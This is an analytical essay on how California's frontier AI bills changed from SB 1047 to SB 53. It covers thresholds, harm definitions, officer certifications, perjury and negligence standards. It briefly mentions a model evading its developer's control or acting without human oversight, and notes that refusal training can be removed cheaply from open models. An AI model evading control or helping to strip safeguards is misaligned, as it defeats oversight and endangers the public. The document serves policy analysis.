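# From safety certifications to published safety frameworks: how California's frontier AI bills changed from SB 1047 to SB 53

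## Two California bills and whom they covered

The California legislature passed SB 1047 and SB 53 a year apart to stop the most powerful artificial intelligence models from helping to kill large numbers of people or doing enormous damage. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat, wrote both bills. SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, would have required developers to take reasonable care against such disasters and send the state a yearly statement of compliance signed by an executive. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow their own safety plans. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" in its analysis of the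 bill.

### Frontier models and why a state would regulate their developers

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis written for the bill's first hearing that spring, gave OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 and Google's Gemini Ultra as examples. Companies train these models by using computers to process a vast body of data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The amount of arithmetic this takes is the model's training compute.

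Because "leading edge" is hard to define in a statute, both bills use compute as a proxy. In an explanation the committee reprinted, Wiener said that average performance rises predictably with training compute, although performance on any one task is harder to predict. The largest models of early 2024 had probably used about 10^25 operations, so a threshold of 10^26, ten times higher, would cover models larger than any yet tested. The threshold identified models that ought to be checked, without implying that they were dangerous. President Biden's executive order on AI had already used the same figure for federal reporting.

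MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, a policy tracker's report from June 2024, counted 643 AI bills in 45 states, the vast majority of them aimed at how people use AI tools and what the tools produce. SB 1047 instead focused on developers, who can test a model before anyone else has it, build in safeguards, guard the weights against theft, or decide not to release it. Someone who builds a biological weapon with a model's help is already committing a crime, and another penalty is unlikely to deter them. There were also very few developers to monitor, since 10^26 operations was then, in the committee's words, "out of reach for all but a handful of entities".

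California law already holds people liable for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care, but that rule mostly applies after the injury, so it offers little protection against a mass-casualty attack. Newsom (2024) noted in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, and accepted that a California-only approach might be warranted while Congress did nothing.

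Opponents disputed the premise that larger models are more dangerous. A coalition of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce told the Senate committee that smaller models could present much greater risks than large ones, and that any compute threshold would be obsolete within a year. Newsom made a similar complaint in his veto. Pillsbury, a law firm, described the wider dispute as one over whether AI laws should regulate models and their developers or the applications people build on them. The coalition had a point, since a small, specialised model for designing pathogens would have escaped SB 1047 and escapes SB 53 too. The legislature conceded this in SB 53's findings, where it said that models from smaller companies may one day need legislation of their own. Still, the objection is weaker when a law uses compute only to decide who has to look for danger, rather than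 to measure the danger itself.

### Who was covered

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models", those whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud-computing prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model, training it further on new data, also counted as a developer if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. The bill would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer buying enough capacity to train a covered model.

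In April 2024, SB 1047 had no cost thresholds, and it also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform about as well as one trained with 10^26 operations. MultiState reported that Wiener's June amendment removed the performance clause and added the $100 million threshold. The $10 million threshold for fine-tuning followed in August, according to Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a summary from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute thresholds by regulation, but not the dollar thresholds, which would have risen only with inflation. In response to concerns about start-ups, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) stressed that only a future legislature could extend the bill to models costing less than $100 million.

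The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and has no price test. It applies to "frontier models", which are foundation models trained with more than that many operations. A foundation model has broad training data, general output and many possible uses. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, that much computing power on it. A company that lightly fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model therefore appears to fall outside this definition, though the wording could be clearer.

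SB 53 also adds a tier for "large frontier developers", those that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone. It must also not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and must respect the law's whistleblower protections. Only large frontier developers must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which describes how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. The clause on civil penalties also names only large frontier developers.

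The two tests can treat the same company differently. Suppose a start-up with generous investors and few customers spends $150 million on a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations. SB 1047 would have imposed all its developer duties on the start-up, while SB 53 imposes only the lighter set until the start-up's revenue passes $500 million. If a company with billions in revenue did a run of the same size for only $60 million because chips had become cheaper, SB 1047 would not have covered the model, but SB 53 would apply to the company in full.

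SB 53 also leaves less to regulators. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, with the first due by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. According to *California's SB 53*, a guide to the law by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General change the definitions directly.

### Critical harm and catastrophic risk

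Each bill has a central term for the disasters it is meant to prevent. SB 1047 uses "critical harm", which a covered model must have caused or "materially enabled". SB 53 uses "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on, use of, or release of a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster of a stated size and type.

| | Critical harm (SB 1047) | Catastrophic risk (SB 53) |
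|---|---|---|
| Human toll | "Mass casualties", with no number | Death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people |
| Financial toll | At least $500 million in damage (not an alternative for weapons) | More than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property |
| Weapons | Creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Expert-level help in creating or releasing such a weapon |
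| Cyberattacks | Attacks on critical infrastructure that a model conducts or gives precise instructions for | Any cyberattack that a model conducts with no meaningful human oversight |
| Other conduct by the model | Acts under limited human oversight that would be crimes of intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Acts with no meaningful human oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft |
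| Escape from control | Not listed | Evading the control of the developer or user |
| Anything else | Other grave harms of comparable severity | Nothing |

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk requires both a specified level of harm and one of several listed ways a model could cause it, and the harm must arise from a single incident. The Future of Privacy Forum guide misreads the definition by listing the level of harm and the ways of causing it as though any one of them were enough. Under the statute, a model that escapes its developer's control but could not plausibly hurt anyone does not pose a catastrophic risk.

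Each definition is wider than the other in some respects. SB 53 has a lower, or at least clearer, threshold for casualties, since under SB 1047 a court would have had to decide how many casualties are "mass". Its threshold for monetary damage is twice as high. The definitions also differ in an important way on cyberattacks. If a person follows a model's precise instructions and knocks out a power grid, that is a critical harm under SB 1047 once the damage is large enough. Under SB 53 it appears not to count as a catastrophic risk, because a human directed the attack and the statute mentions expert help only for weapons. However, SB 53 separately lists a model's escape from human control, while an accidental disaster of that kind would have had to fall under SB 1047's catch-all.

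Both bills exclude harm to which the model did not materially contribute and harm from information that people could get elsewhere. SB 1047 would have applied the second exclusion only if an ordinary person could reasonably find the information. Calvin's example of harm that would still count was a bioweapon made using an expert synthesis of obscure virology papers. SB 53 excludes harm from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, without specifying who must be able to find it. It also excludes lawful federal government activity and losses in share value.

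### Three kinds of legal duty

A law can require a company to certify its own safety, meet a standard of conduct, or publish a plan and follow it.

Suppose a pool owner must sign a form each spring telling the county that the pool meets its safety rules. This is a duty to attest, and the owner breaks it by not filing or by signing something false. SB 1047 would have imposed such a duty by requiring an annual statement of compliance, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior and sent to the Attorney General.

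Suppose instead that the owner must take reasonable care to keep swimmers from drowning. That is a standard of conduct, and a court applies it by looking at what the owner did, regardless of the paperwork. SB 1047 also set standards of conduct. It would have required developers to take reasonable care and barred them from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm.

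Under SB 53's main duty, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its safety framework. A similar law for swimming pools would require the owner to post a safety plan and follow it. If the plan promised two lifeguards and only one turned up, the owner would have broken the law even if no one was harmed. But an owner who promised one lifeguard and supplied one would have complied, even if any careful owner would have hired two.

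SB 1047 required developers to publish a redacted safety and security protocol and implement it as written. It also required a signed statement of compliance and banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models. SB 53 has neither the signed statement nor the ban.

### Timeline

FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) and LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) record the votes and the dates of each draft. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) and *SB 53* (2025) collect the official digests, which show much of what changed between drafts.

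- 7 February 2024: Wiener introduces SB 1047.
- 20 March to 16 May 2024: the bill goes through five amended versions in the Senate, which passes it 32–1 on 21 May.
- 5 June to 3 July 2024: three more versions follow in the Assembly. The June changes add the $100 million test and remove an exemption for models that their developers had found free of hazardous capabilities.
- 19 and 22 August 2024: the last two amended versions appear. A certification under penalty of perjury becomes a statement of compliance, and "reasonable care" replaces "reasonable assurance".
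- 28 and 29 August 2024: the Assembly passes the bill 48–16 and the Senate agrees to the amendments 30–9.
- 29 September 2024: Newsom vetoes it.
- 7 January 2025: Wiener introduces SB 53, at this point only a declaration that the legislature intends to act on frontier models.
- 27 February to 28 May 2025: SB 53 becomes a bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. The Senate passes it 37–0.
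- 8 and 17 July 2025: the first July rewrite adds a duty to publish a safety and security protocol. The second adds yearly outside audits from 2030.
- 2 and 5 September 2025: the audits go, and then the frontier AI framework replaces the protocol.
- 12 and 13 September 2025: the Assembly passes SB 53 by 59–7 and the Senate agrees by 29–8.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs it, a year to the day after the veto.
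- 1 January 2026: SB 53 takes effect, the date given in the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

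## What SB 1047 asked developers to certify, draft by draft

SB 1047 originally included two certifications. A developer could certify that a model could not help cause a disaster, which exempted the model from most of the bill. For every other covered model, a senior executive had to certify each year that the company was complying with the law.

Of the twelve versions listed in LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024), those of 16 April, 20 June and 19 August changed the attestations most. The legislative history in LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024), which runs to early July, gives the same dates for the first two.

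### The positive safety determination

The bill Wiener introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), let a developer make a "positive safety determination" about a model if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. The developer had to allow for a reasonable safety margin and for changes people might make to the model after training.

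A model had a hazardous capability if someone could use it to cause a critical harm, a term the February text defined much as the final one did. The harm also had to be significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model, so a model that could only repeat a chemistry textbook would not have had a hazardous capability. But the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out in June that this test might also exclude a robot that went on a stabbing spree, because its maker could have stabbed people just as easily without it.

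Because of the safety margin, a developer could not make the determination for a model that fell just short of a hazardous capability. For example, a model that got most of the steps for making a nerve agent right would have been too close, even if it could not guide a novice through the whole process. The bill did not specify how wide the margin had to be.

The allowance for later changes was at least as demanding. It covered further training, access to new tools or data, the removal of safeguards, and combining the model with other software. Developers usually train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but other people can often train the refusals away. A model that could explain how to make a pathogen would therefore have failed even if it had been trained to refuse. The definition of a hazardous capability also included abilities that would appear only after outside experts modified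 the model to demonstrate them, so the developer had to rule out any hazardous capability that a skilled person could draw out of the model.

A developer could make the determination before or after training. Before training, it had to check whether the planned model would score lower on every relevant benchmark than either a smaller model that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities" or a model that already had its own determination. If so, the developer could make the determination, and then had to file a certificate explaining the basis for it with the Frontier Model Division, an office the bill would have created in the state's Department of Technology. Otherwise, it had to test the model after training and decide again. If the model passed, the developer had to file a certificate that included the test methods and results within 30 days after release.

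These rules favoured companies behind the frontier. A developer training the most capable model could not claim that its model would score lower than an existing one, so it had to wait until it had tested the model. If the model passed, any rival building a weaker one could cite the result to clear its own model before training began.

A positive safety determination exempted a developer from the yearly certification and from the bill's main duties before training and release. Without one, before training a model, the developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, build in the ability to shut it down, follow official guidance and industry best practice, and write a safety and security protocol. It also had to hold off training if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Before release, it had to put safeguards in place, and hold off again if the risk was still unreasonable.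 Under the February text, developers with a determination still had some smaller duties, such as reporting safety incidents within 72 hours and publishing a price list.

An "unreasonable" determination did not relieve a developer of any duties. A determination was unreasonable if the developer had overlooked a reasonably foreseeable risk or weakness in its testing. The bill treated a risk or weakness as foreseeable only if one of these had identified it by the time of release: another developer of a comparable model, the federal AI Safety Institute, the Frontier Model Division, or a standards or testing body that one of those two agencies had cited.

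### The limited duty exemption and its removal

The 20 March text added protection for honest mistakes. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, a developer that made a good-faith error would still be in compliance if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had met the other requirements. The protection applied only to determinations made before training, and it did not help a company that discovered its mistake a year after release. That company would have had to argue that its determination was reasonable at the time.

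The California Legislature's 16 April text renamed the positive safety determination the "limited duty exemption", which described its legal effect and no longer suggested that the developer had found the model safe in general. The February text required a developer to decide before training whether it could make the finding ("shall determine"). The new version made this optional ("may determine"), so a company that expected its model not to qualify could skip the question and take the precautions. The April text also removed the requirement to report the theft of an exempt model's weights.

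By 5 June the test now required the developer to provide "reasonable assurance" that the model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to one. The bill specified that this did not mean full or practical certainty. The Assembly committee considered the bill on 18 June, proposed amendments that abolished the exemption, and approved the amended bill by 8 votes to 0. The text of 20 June is the first without the exemption.

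The committee gave two reasons. It found it confusing that developers should assess a model "before it exists". It also thought the bill assumed that models above the compute threshold are inherently risky, in which case exempting some of them made little sense. The second reason is hard to reconcile with Wiener's own account, which was that the threshold picked out models worth checking. If so, some models should pass the check and be exempt.

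*Thoughts on SB 1047*, a LessWrong essay about how well the bill targeted dangerous models, argued that the change was regrettable because it raised costs without improving safety. This seems right for developers well behind the frontier, who could have used the exemption to avoid writing a full protocol for a model plainly weaker than others already in use. After June they had to write the protocol anyway, although they could still argue in it that the model was too weak to be dangerous. But there were probably few such developers, because the amendment of 5 June had already excluded every model that cost less than $100 million to train.

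Another good argument for removing the exemption, which the committee did not make, was that it rewarded developers for failing to find hazardous capabilities, which is easiest to do by testing badly. The rule on unreasonable determinations limited this problem only where someone else had already identified the weakness in the tests. Once every developer of a covered model had the same duties, a company no longer gained an exemption by overlooking a hazardous capability.

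### The compliance certification

From the February draft onwards, the bill required a yearly filing in which the chief technology officer or someone more senior certified "compliance with the requirements of this section", meaning the whole section that set out a developer's safety duties. At first this requirement applied only to models without a positive safety determination. The filing went to the Frontier Model Division, which had to review the certifications and publish a summary of its findings, and could charge a fee for each submission.

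The officer also had to describe the hazardous capabilities the model had or might have, report test results, and assess the risk that the company's protocol would fail to prevent harm even if everyone followed it. A truthful certification could therefore have contained alarming information, for example that the model could help an expert design a pathogen and that the filters blocking such requests might not stop a determined attacker.

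The duties in that section also included not releasing a model while it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An officer who certified compliance was therefore certifying that the risk was not unreasonable, or that the company had held the model back. Every amendment kept this implicit claim about safety, and one in June strengthened it. The bill had required developers to "refrain" from releasing such models, and the Assembly committee worried that this only obliged them to try. Its amendment replaced the word with a plain prohibition.

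The 20 June text made three other changes to the filing. With the exemption gone, every developer of a covered model had to file for as long as the model, or any copy under the developer's control, remained in use or on offer. The first filing was due within 30 days of release. The officer had to explain how they had checked the company's compliance, including which materials they had read, which tests supported the certification, and how to contact any outsiders they had relied on.

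That last requirement was probably the most useful. A chief technology officer cannot personally inspect every cybersecurity control and test result, and a signature alone would not have shown whether they had looked. With a description of the process, an investigator could have asked the named outsiders what they had confirmed. Starting in 2028, the same text would also have required developers to attach a certificate from an accredited auditor.

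The June amendments also closed a loophole that could have made the certification meaningless. Under the earlier drafts, most duties applied only to "nonderivative" models, and an unmodified copy counted as derivative. The Assembly committee realised that a developer could train a model, copy it onto other hardware, and claim that the copy was exempt. The new text made developers responsible for copies of their models too.

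### What the penalty of perjury added

In the February draft, the words "under penalty of perjury" appeared only in the provision on determinations made before training. The certificate filed after testing and the yearly certification did not have them, although the official summary at the front of the bill mentioned an expansion of the crime of perjury right after describing the yearly filing. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March text suggested that Wiener might make the later certificates match the first. By 16 April, all three were under penalty of perjury.

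Under section 118 of California's Penal Code, a person commits perjury if they certify something under penalty of perjury, where the law permits such a certificate, and wilfully state as true a material matter they know to be false. The sentence is two, three or four years. The company would have paid SB 1047's civil penalties, which in the spring texts could reach 10 per cent of a model's development cost for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones, but the individual who signed the certificate would have faced any perjury charge.

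A false certification would have been perjury only if the officer who signed it knew it was false. If a company tested its model honestly, certified that it had no hazardous capability, and learned a year later that it did, the officer would not have committed perjury. An officer who certified that the model could not help to build a chemical weapon, after testers had said that it could, clearly would have. Inventing test results would also have been perjury if the results were material, even if the model later turned out to be harmless.

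Under Section 125 of the same code, an unqualified statement of something a person does not know to be true is equivalent to a statement of something they know to be false. An officer who stated without qualification that a model could not help anyone make a weapon would have been taking a risk, because nobody could know that. It would have been much safer to write that the company had run certain tests, found no such ability, and concluded on that basis that the model qualified. Officers could have written this way because the bill required the basis for the determination as well as the conclusion.

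### August: a statement to the Attorney General

Wiener announced further amendments on 15 August, and the next printed text is dated 19 August. The amendments dropped the Frontier Model Division, renamed the certification a "statement of compliance", and required developers to submit it to the Attorney General instead. They also removed the penalty of perjury. According to Calvin, the bill now imposed no new criminal liability, and existing law on submitting false documents to a public agency would cover the statements.

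Calvin did not specify which law. The most obvious candidate is section 115 of the Penal Code, which makes it a felony to knowingly offer a false or forged instrument for filing in a public office. An executive who lied to the Attorney General might still have committed a felony, but this was less certain than before because a defendant could have argued that a statement of compliance was not an "instrument" under section 115. Section 125's strict rule on unqualified statements would also no longer have applied, because it is part of perjury law.

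The amendment mattered more for false statements that did no damage. The final text of SB 1047 allowed civil penalties for a developer's safety violations only if they caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. If a company claimed to have run tests that it had skipped, and the model turned out to be harmless, the Attorney General could have asked a court for an injunction or a declaration that the company had broken the law, but could not have obtained a civil penalty under the bill. Under the spring texts, the same lie would have exposed the officer to prosecution for perjury and the company to a large fine.

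The contents of the filing barely changed. The officer still had to assess the critical harms the model might cause, the chance that the protocol would prove insufficient, and how they had verified compliance. The deadline became slightly stricter, because the first statement was now due within 30 days of any use beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance. A company that used a new model internally for any other purpose could not have waited until its public release to file.

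With the Division gone, it was less clear who would read the statements. Calvin listed three of its responsibilities that moved to the Government Operations Agency: updating the compute threshold, issuing safety guidance, and regulating auditors. The list did not include reviewing certifications each year and publishing a summary. In exchange, developers had to publish redacted versions of their protocols and audit reports, which earlier drafts had required them to send only to the state. The final text did not require them to publish the statement of compliance. It exempted the protocol and the audit report from California's public records law but did not mention the statement, so a journalist might have been able to get it through a records request.

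### One model under three texts

Suppose a company is about to spend $200 million training a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and expects it to be the most capable in the world. Because no existing model is stronger, the company cannot clear this one before training by comparing it with another. The documents its officers would have had to file depend on the draft of the bill and on the test results.

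| | February text | April text | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Must consider a determination, cannot make one, and files no certificate | May skip the question, and files no certificate | No determination exists, and the company files no statement yet |
| If tests rule out a hazardous capability | One certificate with methods and results, then no yearly filing | The same certificate, under penalty of perjury | A statement of compliance soon after first use, then one each year |
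| If tests find a hazardous capability | A compliance certification each year | The same certification, under penalty of perjury | A statement of compliance soon after first use, then one each year |
| Recipient | Frontier Model Division | Frontier Model Division | Attorney General |

Now suppose the model refuses to discuss nerve agents, but a team of chemists gets useful help from it after training away the refusals. The company plans to keep the weights on its own servers, where outsiders cannot modify them, and to screen every request.

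Under the February and April drafts, this model could not have qualified for the exemption, because the company had to consider what people could do by removing the safeguards. The company could still have released it if the servers and the screening reduced the risk to a reasonable level. Its chief technology officer would then have certified compliance each year and told the state about the nerve agents and the chance that the screening would fail. Under the April draft, an officer who knowingly left out the chemists' result and reported clean tests would have risked prison.

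Under the final text, the officer would have signed much the same account, addressed to the Attorney General. It would not have been under penalty of perjury, but the law on false filings might have applied. The intermediate text of 20 June had the strictest combination of terms, with no exemption for the company and every certification filed under penalty of perjury.

### Can anyone certify that a capability is absent?

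Trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill required developers to make the positive safety determination before training a model, even though they could not test the model until they had trained it. The associations called this a "perpetual catch-22" that would stop developers from training frontier models.

The Senate Judiciary Committee replied that the coalition had misread the bill. A developer had to determine whether it *could* make a positive safety determination. The committee expected that most could not do so before training, but they could still train their models once they had put the required precautions in place. The committee was right about the text, and the objection became weaker still in April, when even considering the exemption became optional. The Chamber nevertheless repeated the argument in June, using the exemption's new name,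 and the Assembly committee agreed that the bill put developers in an impossible position.

A better version of the objection is that testing can prove only that a model has a capability, not that it lacks one. If testers fail to get instructions for a weapon, the model may be unable to produce them, or the testers may not have found the right prompt, tool or further training. The determination also had to cover modifications that other people might make later, so a developer that published its weights would have been vouching for what strangers could do with them for years.

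SB 1047 asked developers to certify a reasonable conclusion rather than a proof. Similarly, a doctor who certifies that a patient is fit to dive confirms that a proper examination found no reason to forbid it, but does not promise that the patient will never have a heart attack underwater. The bill called for tests and the basis for the developer's conclusion, and held the developer at fault only for overlooking foreseeable dangers.

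This is a good reply when the model is weak. If a model cannot answer undergraduate chemistry questions, a developer can reasonably conclude that no prompt will turn it into a weapons expert. If a model already performs like a good chemist, a failed test is much weaker evidence that it lacks dangerous capabilities, and the requirement that it not even "come close" becomes very hard to meet. But the determination was meant to exempt weak models from the bill and keep strong ones covered, so it was not a defect that the developer of a very capable model could not honestly sign it.

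The reply is less convincing about the method. Doctors broadly agree on how to examine a diver, but in 2024 there was no comparable agreement on how to test a model for hazardous capabilities, or on how close to having them was too close. Two competent companies could reasonably have reached opposite conclusions about the same model.

Chamber of Progress, another industry group, went further and dismissed the harms as imaginary. The Senate committee answered that leading figures in the industry had publicly warned of catastrophic risks. The group also told the committee that the certification requirements were "hopelessly unworkable" because developers would have to guard against every conceivable harm, but the bill covered a much narrower set of harms.

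### The precedent of Sarbanes-Oxley

Public companies in the United States have had to file officer certifications since 2002, when Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to certify, for each quarterly and annual report, that they have reviewed it, that to their knowledge it contains no materially untrue statement, that the accounts fairly present the company's condition, and that they have evaluated the company's internal controls. Section 906 requires a further certification, with criminal penalties of up to ten years in prison for an officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet the requirements, and up to twenty if the officer does so wilfully.

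SB 1047's compliance certification followed the same logic. A named executive who has to sign is more likely to ask questions first, and cannot easily claim afterwards that compliance was someone else's job. From June, the bill also required the officer to describe how they had verified compliance, which served a similar purpose to the evaluation of internal controls. The penalties in section 906 are much harsher than California's penalties for perjury, though both depend on what the officer knew.

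Researchers have disagreed about whether investors learned anything from the signatures. Shortly before the Act passed, the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the heads of 947 large companies to swear to the accuracy of their recent reports. *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (Chang, Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2006) found that share prices rose at companies that certified and that the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed, a sign that investors trusted the accounts more. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) examined the same order and found that the market hardly reacted, whether a company certified or not.

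*Did Conservatism in Financial Reporting Increase after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act?* (Lobo and Zhou, 2006) found that companies reported their earnings more cautiously once the certification rules were in place. *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) found that after 2002 managers inflated profits less through accounting choices but more through business decisions, such as cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward, which left the accounts technically accurate. Neither study can separate the effect of the certifications from the effects of the rest of the Act or the shock of the scandals.

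Criminal enforcement against chief executives proved difficult. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive tried under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's certification rules. Several of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to a huge accounting fraud and testified against him. Scrushy said they had deceived him, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him on every count. An AI executive accused of perjury could have offered the same defence, especially if the safety team had never shared the alarming test results.

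On this evidence, SB 1047's certification would probably have made executives ask for better records and more careful wording. Whether it would have made models safer is less clear. An officer who certifies accounts can rely on detailed accounting standards and on an outside auditor who has applied them. SB 1047 also provided for auditors, but officers had no equivalent standards for judging whether a model posed an unreasonable risk.

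## Reasonable assurance and reasonable care

Until August 2024, SB 1047's drafts required developers to have "reasonable assurance" that their models would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The August amendments replaced this with a duty to take "reasonable care" to avoid such a risk. This shifted the standard from the quality of the safety evidence to the developer's conduct, which can be good even when the evidence is poor.

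### What reasonable assurance required

The bill specified only that reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty. *AS 1000* (2024), a standard from the PCAOB, which regulates the auditors of American public companies, defines the term more fully. It describes reasonable assurance as "a high level of assurance" short of absolute assurance. An auditor reaches it by gathering enough evidence to reduce audit risk to an appropriately low level. Audit risk is the risk of giving the wrong opinion on accounts that contain a serious error. An auditor who cannot get enough evidence must decline to give an opinion or withdraw.

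The PCAOB standard also connects the two ideas by requiring auditors to act with reasonable care and diligence in order to obtain reasonable assurance. SB 1047 did not refer to auditing standards, so the standard's definition would not have bound a California court, but a judge deciding what the bill meant might well have started with it.

The June text, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed with its analysis, required a developer to write a safety and security protocol before training a model. The protocol, if followed, had to provide reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also had to identify "specific tests and test results" that would be enough to provide this assurance, both for the model and for versions that other people had modified.

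For example, a company might have said that it would give twenty biologists a month with an unrestricted copy of the model, and accept the model if they did no better at planning a dangerous experiment than a similar group using a search engine. It would then have had to defend the claim that this result justified a high level of confidence. A company that could not name any result that would justify that confidence could not have written an adequate protocol, so it could not lawfully have started training.

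The company did not have to show that the model was harmless. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) reports that opponents often described the standard as a demand for proof that no possible use of a model would cause a catastrophe, a proof that researchers at Caltech called "virtually impossible". The bill's definition ruled out that reading. Brookings thought the misreading probably helped to get the standard removed.

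### Reasonable care and unreasonable risk

Reasonable care is the ordinary standard in negligence law. Calvin defined it as the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. Courts apply it objectively, so a developer that honestly did its best is still negligent if a reasonable company would have done more.

The standard allows some risk. The policy group Fathom describes negligence as conduct that creates, or fails to avoid, unreasonable risks of foreseeable harm. A pharmacy that sells painkillers knows that a customer may overdose, but it is negligent only if it does something unreasonable, such as leaving the dose off the label.

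The California Legislature's final text required developers to take reasonable care to avoid producing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and to test for that risk. Before release, they also had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to make sure investigators could trace any harm back to the model.

The August amendments also changed when developers had to choose their tests. Calvin explained that testing can be iterative, so a company may not know before training which tests it will need. The final text required only a testing procedure before training. Before release, the company had to record the tests it had run and their results, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.

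The bill banned release "if there is an unreasonable risk" but never defined "unreasonable risk". Read literally, the ban applied even if the developer had been careful. Suppose a company took reasonable care, testing its model as well as anyone could, but missed a way to get a recipe for a nerve agent out of it. The ban would still apply, because the risk existed even if nobody could have known about it. A court might have avoided this result by counting only the risks that a careful developer would have foreseen, as negligence law does. Otherwise, the final bill would have been stricter than the phrase "reasonable care" suggests.

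### The listed factors

The final text listed four considerations for deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, and described them all as "relevant but not conclusive":

- the quality of its safety and security protocol
- how faithfully it had implemented and followed the protocol
- whether the protocol was worse than, comparable to or better than those of companies with similarly powerful models, both on paper and in practice
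- how rigorously it had investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risks of critical harm.

Developers also had to consider industry best practices and guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, California's Government Operations Agency and other reputable bodies. The bill had originally required them to implement the guidance, but the Assembly committee's June amendments removed that requirement.

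The comparison with other companies would have hurt a developer whose testing was much worse than its rivals'. If the whole industry tested badly, the comparison would have given a developer some limited help, because negligence law treats common practice as evidence but not as a complete defence. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand cited an 1843 case in which a court held a schooner liable for breaking loose in a gale and running down another ship, even though its owners had followed the harbour's custom in leaving nobody on board.

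### The negligence calculation

*Carroll Towing*, a case best known for its formula, arose from an accident in New York Harbor in January 1944. A tug's crew adjusted the mooring lines of a row of barges, and the barges soon broke loose. One of them, the *Anna C*, hit a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the *Anna C* afloat, but nobody noticed the leak because the barge's attendant had gone ashore the previous afternoon. The barge sank with its cargo of flour.

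The court had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame because the attendant was away. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of taking precautions (B). The owner is negligent if it leaves out a precaution for which

B < P × L.

The court held that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, and made it bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

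A precaution rarely removes the whole risk, so P should be the amount by which the precaution reduces the probability of harm. Suppose a company has trained a model and estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance that criminals will use it to attack a power grid and cause $2 billion of damage. A system for monitoring users would cost $1 million and reduce the chance to 1 in 5,000. This reduction of 0.0008 lowers the expected damage by 0.0008 × $2 billion, or $1.6 million. That is more than the system costs, so reasonable care requires the company to use it.

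Now suppose the company could halve the remaining risk by delaying the release for more tests, at a cost of $5 million. The delay would lower the probability of a disaster by a further 0.0001, which is worth only $200,000. On this calculation, the remaining 1 in 5,000 chance of a disaster is a reasonable risk, and the company can release the model without the delay.

The calculation can also show that a safeguard is nearly worthless. Brookings noted that people could remove the safeguards from the leading open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. If such a model could help cause a catastrophe, the precaution worth taking might be to keep the weights private, and a jury could have found publishing them negligent.

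### Unknown probabilities and enormous losses

Hand could review more than a dozen earlier cases about unattended vessels, but nobody has a comparable record of catastrophes caused by AI models. Even for barges, the numbers were mostly hypothetical. In a later case, *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949), Hand conceded that the burden of taking care was the only one of the three quantities that anyone could ever estimate, and that often even that could not be estimated.

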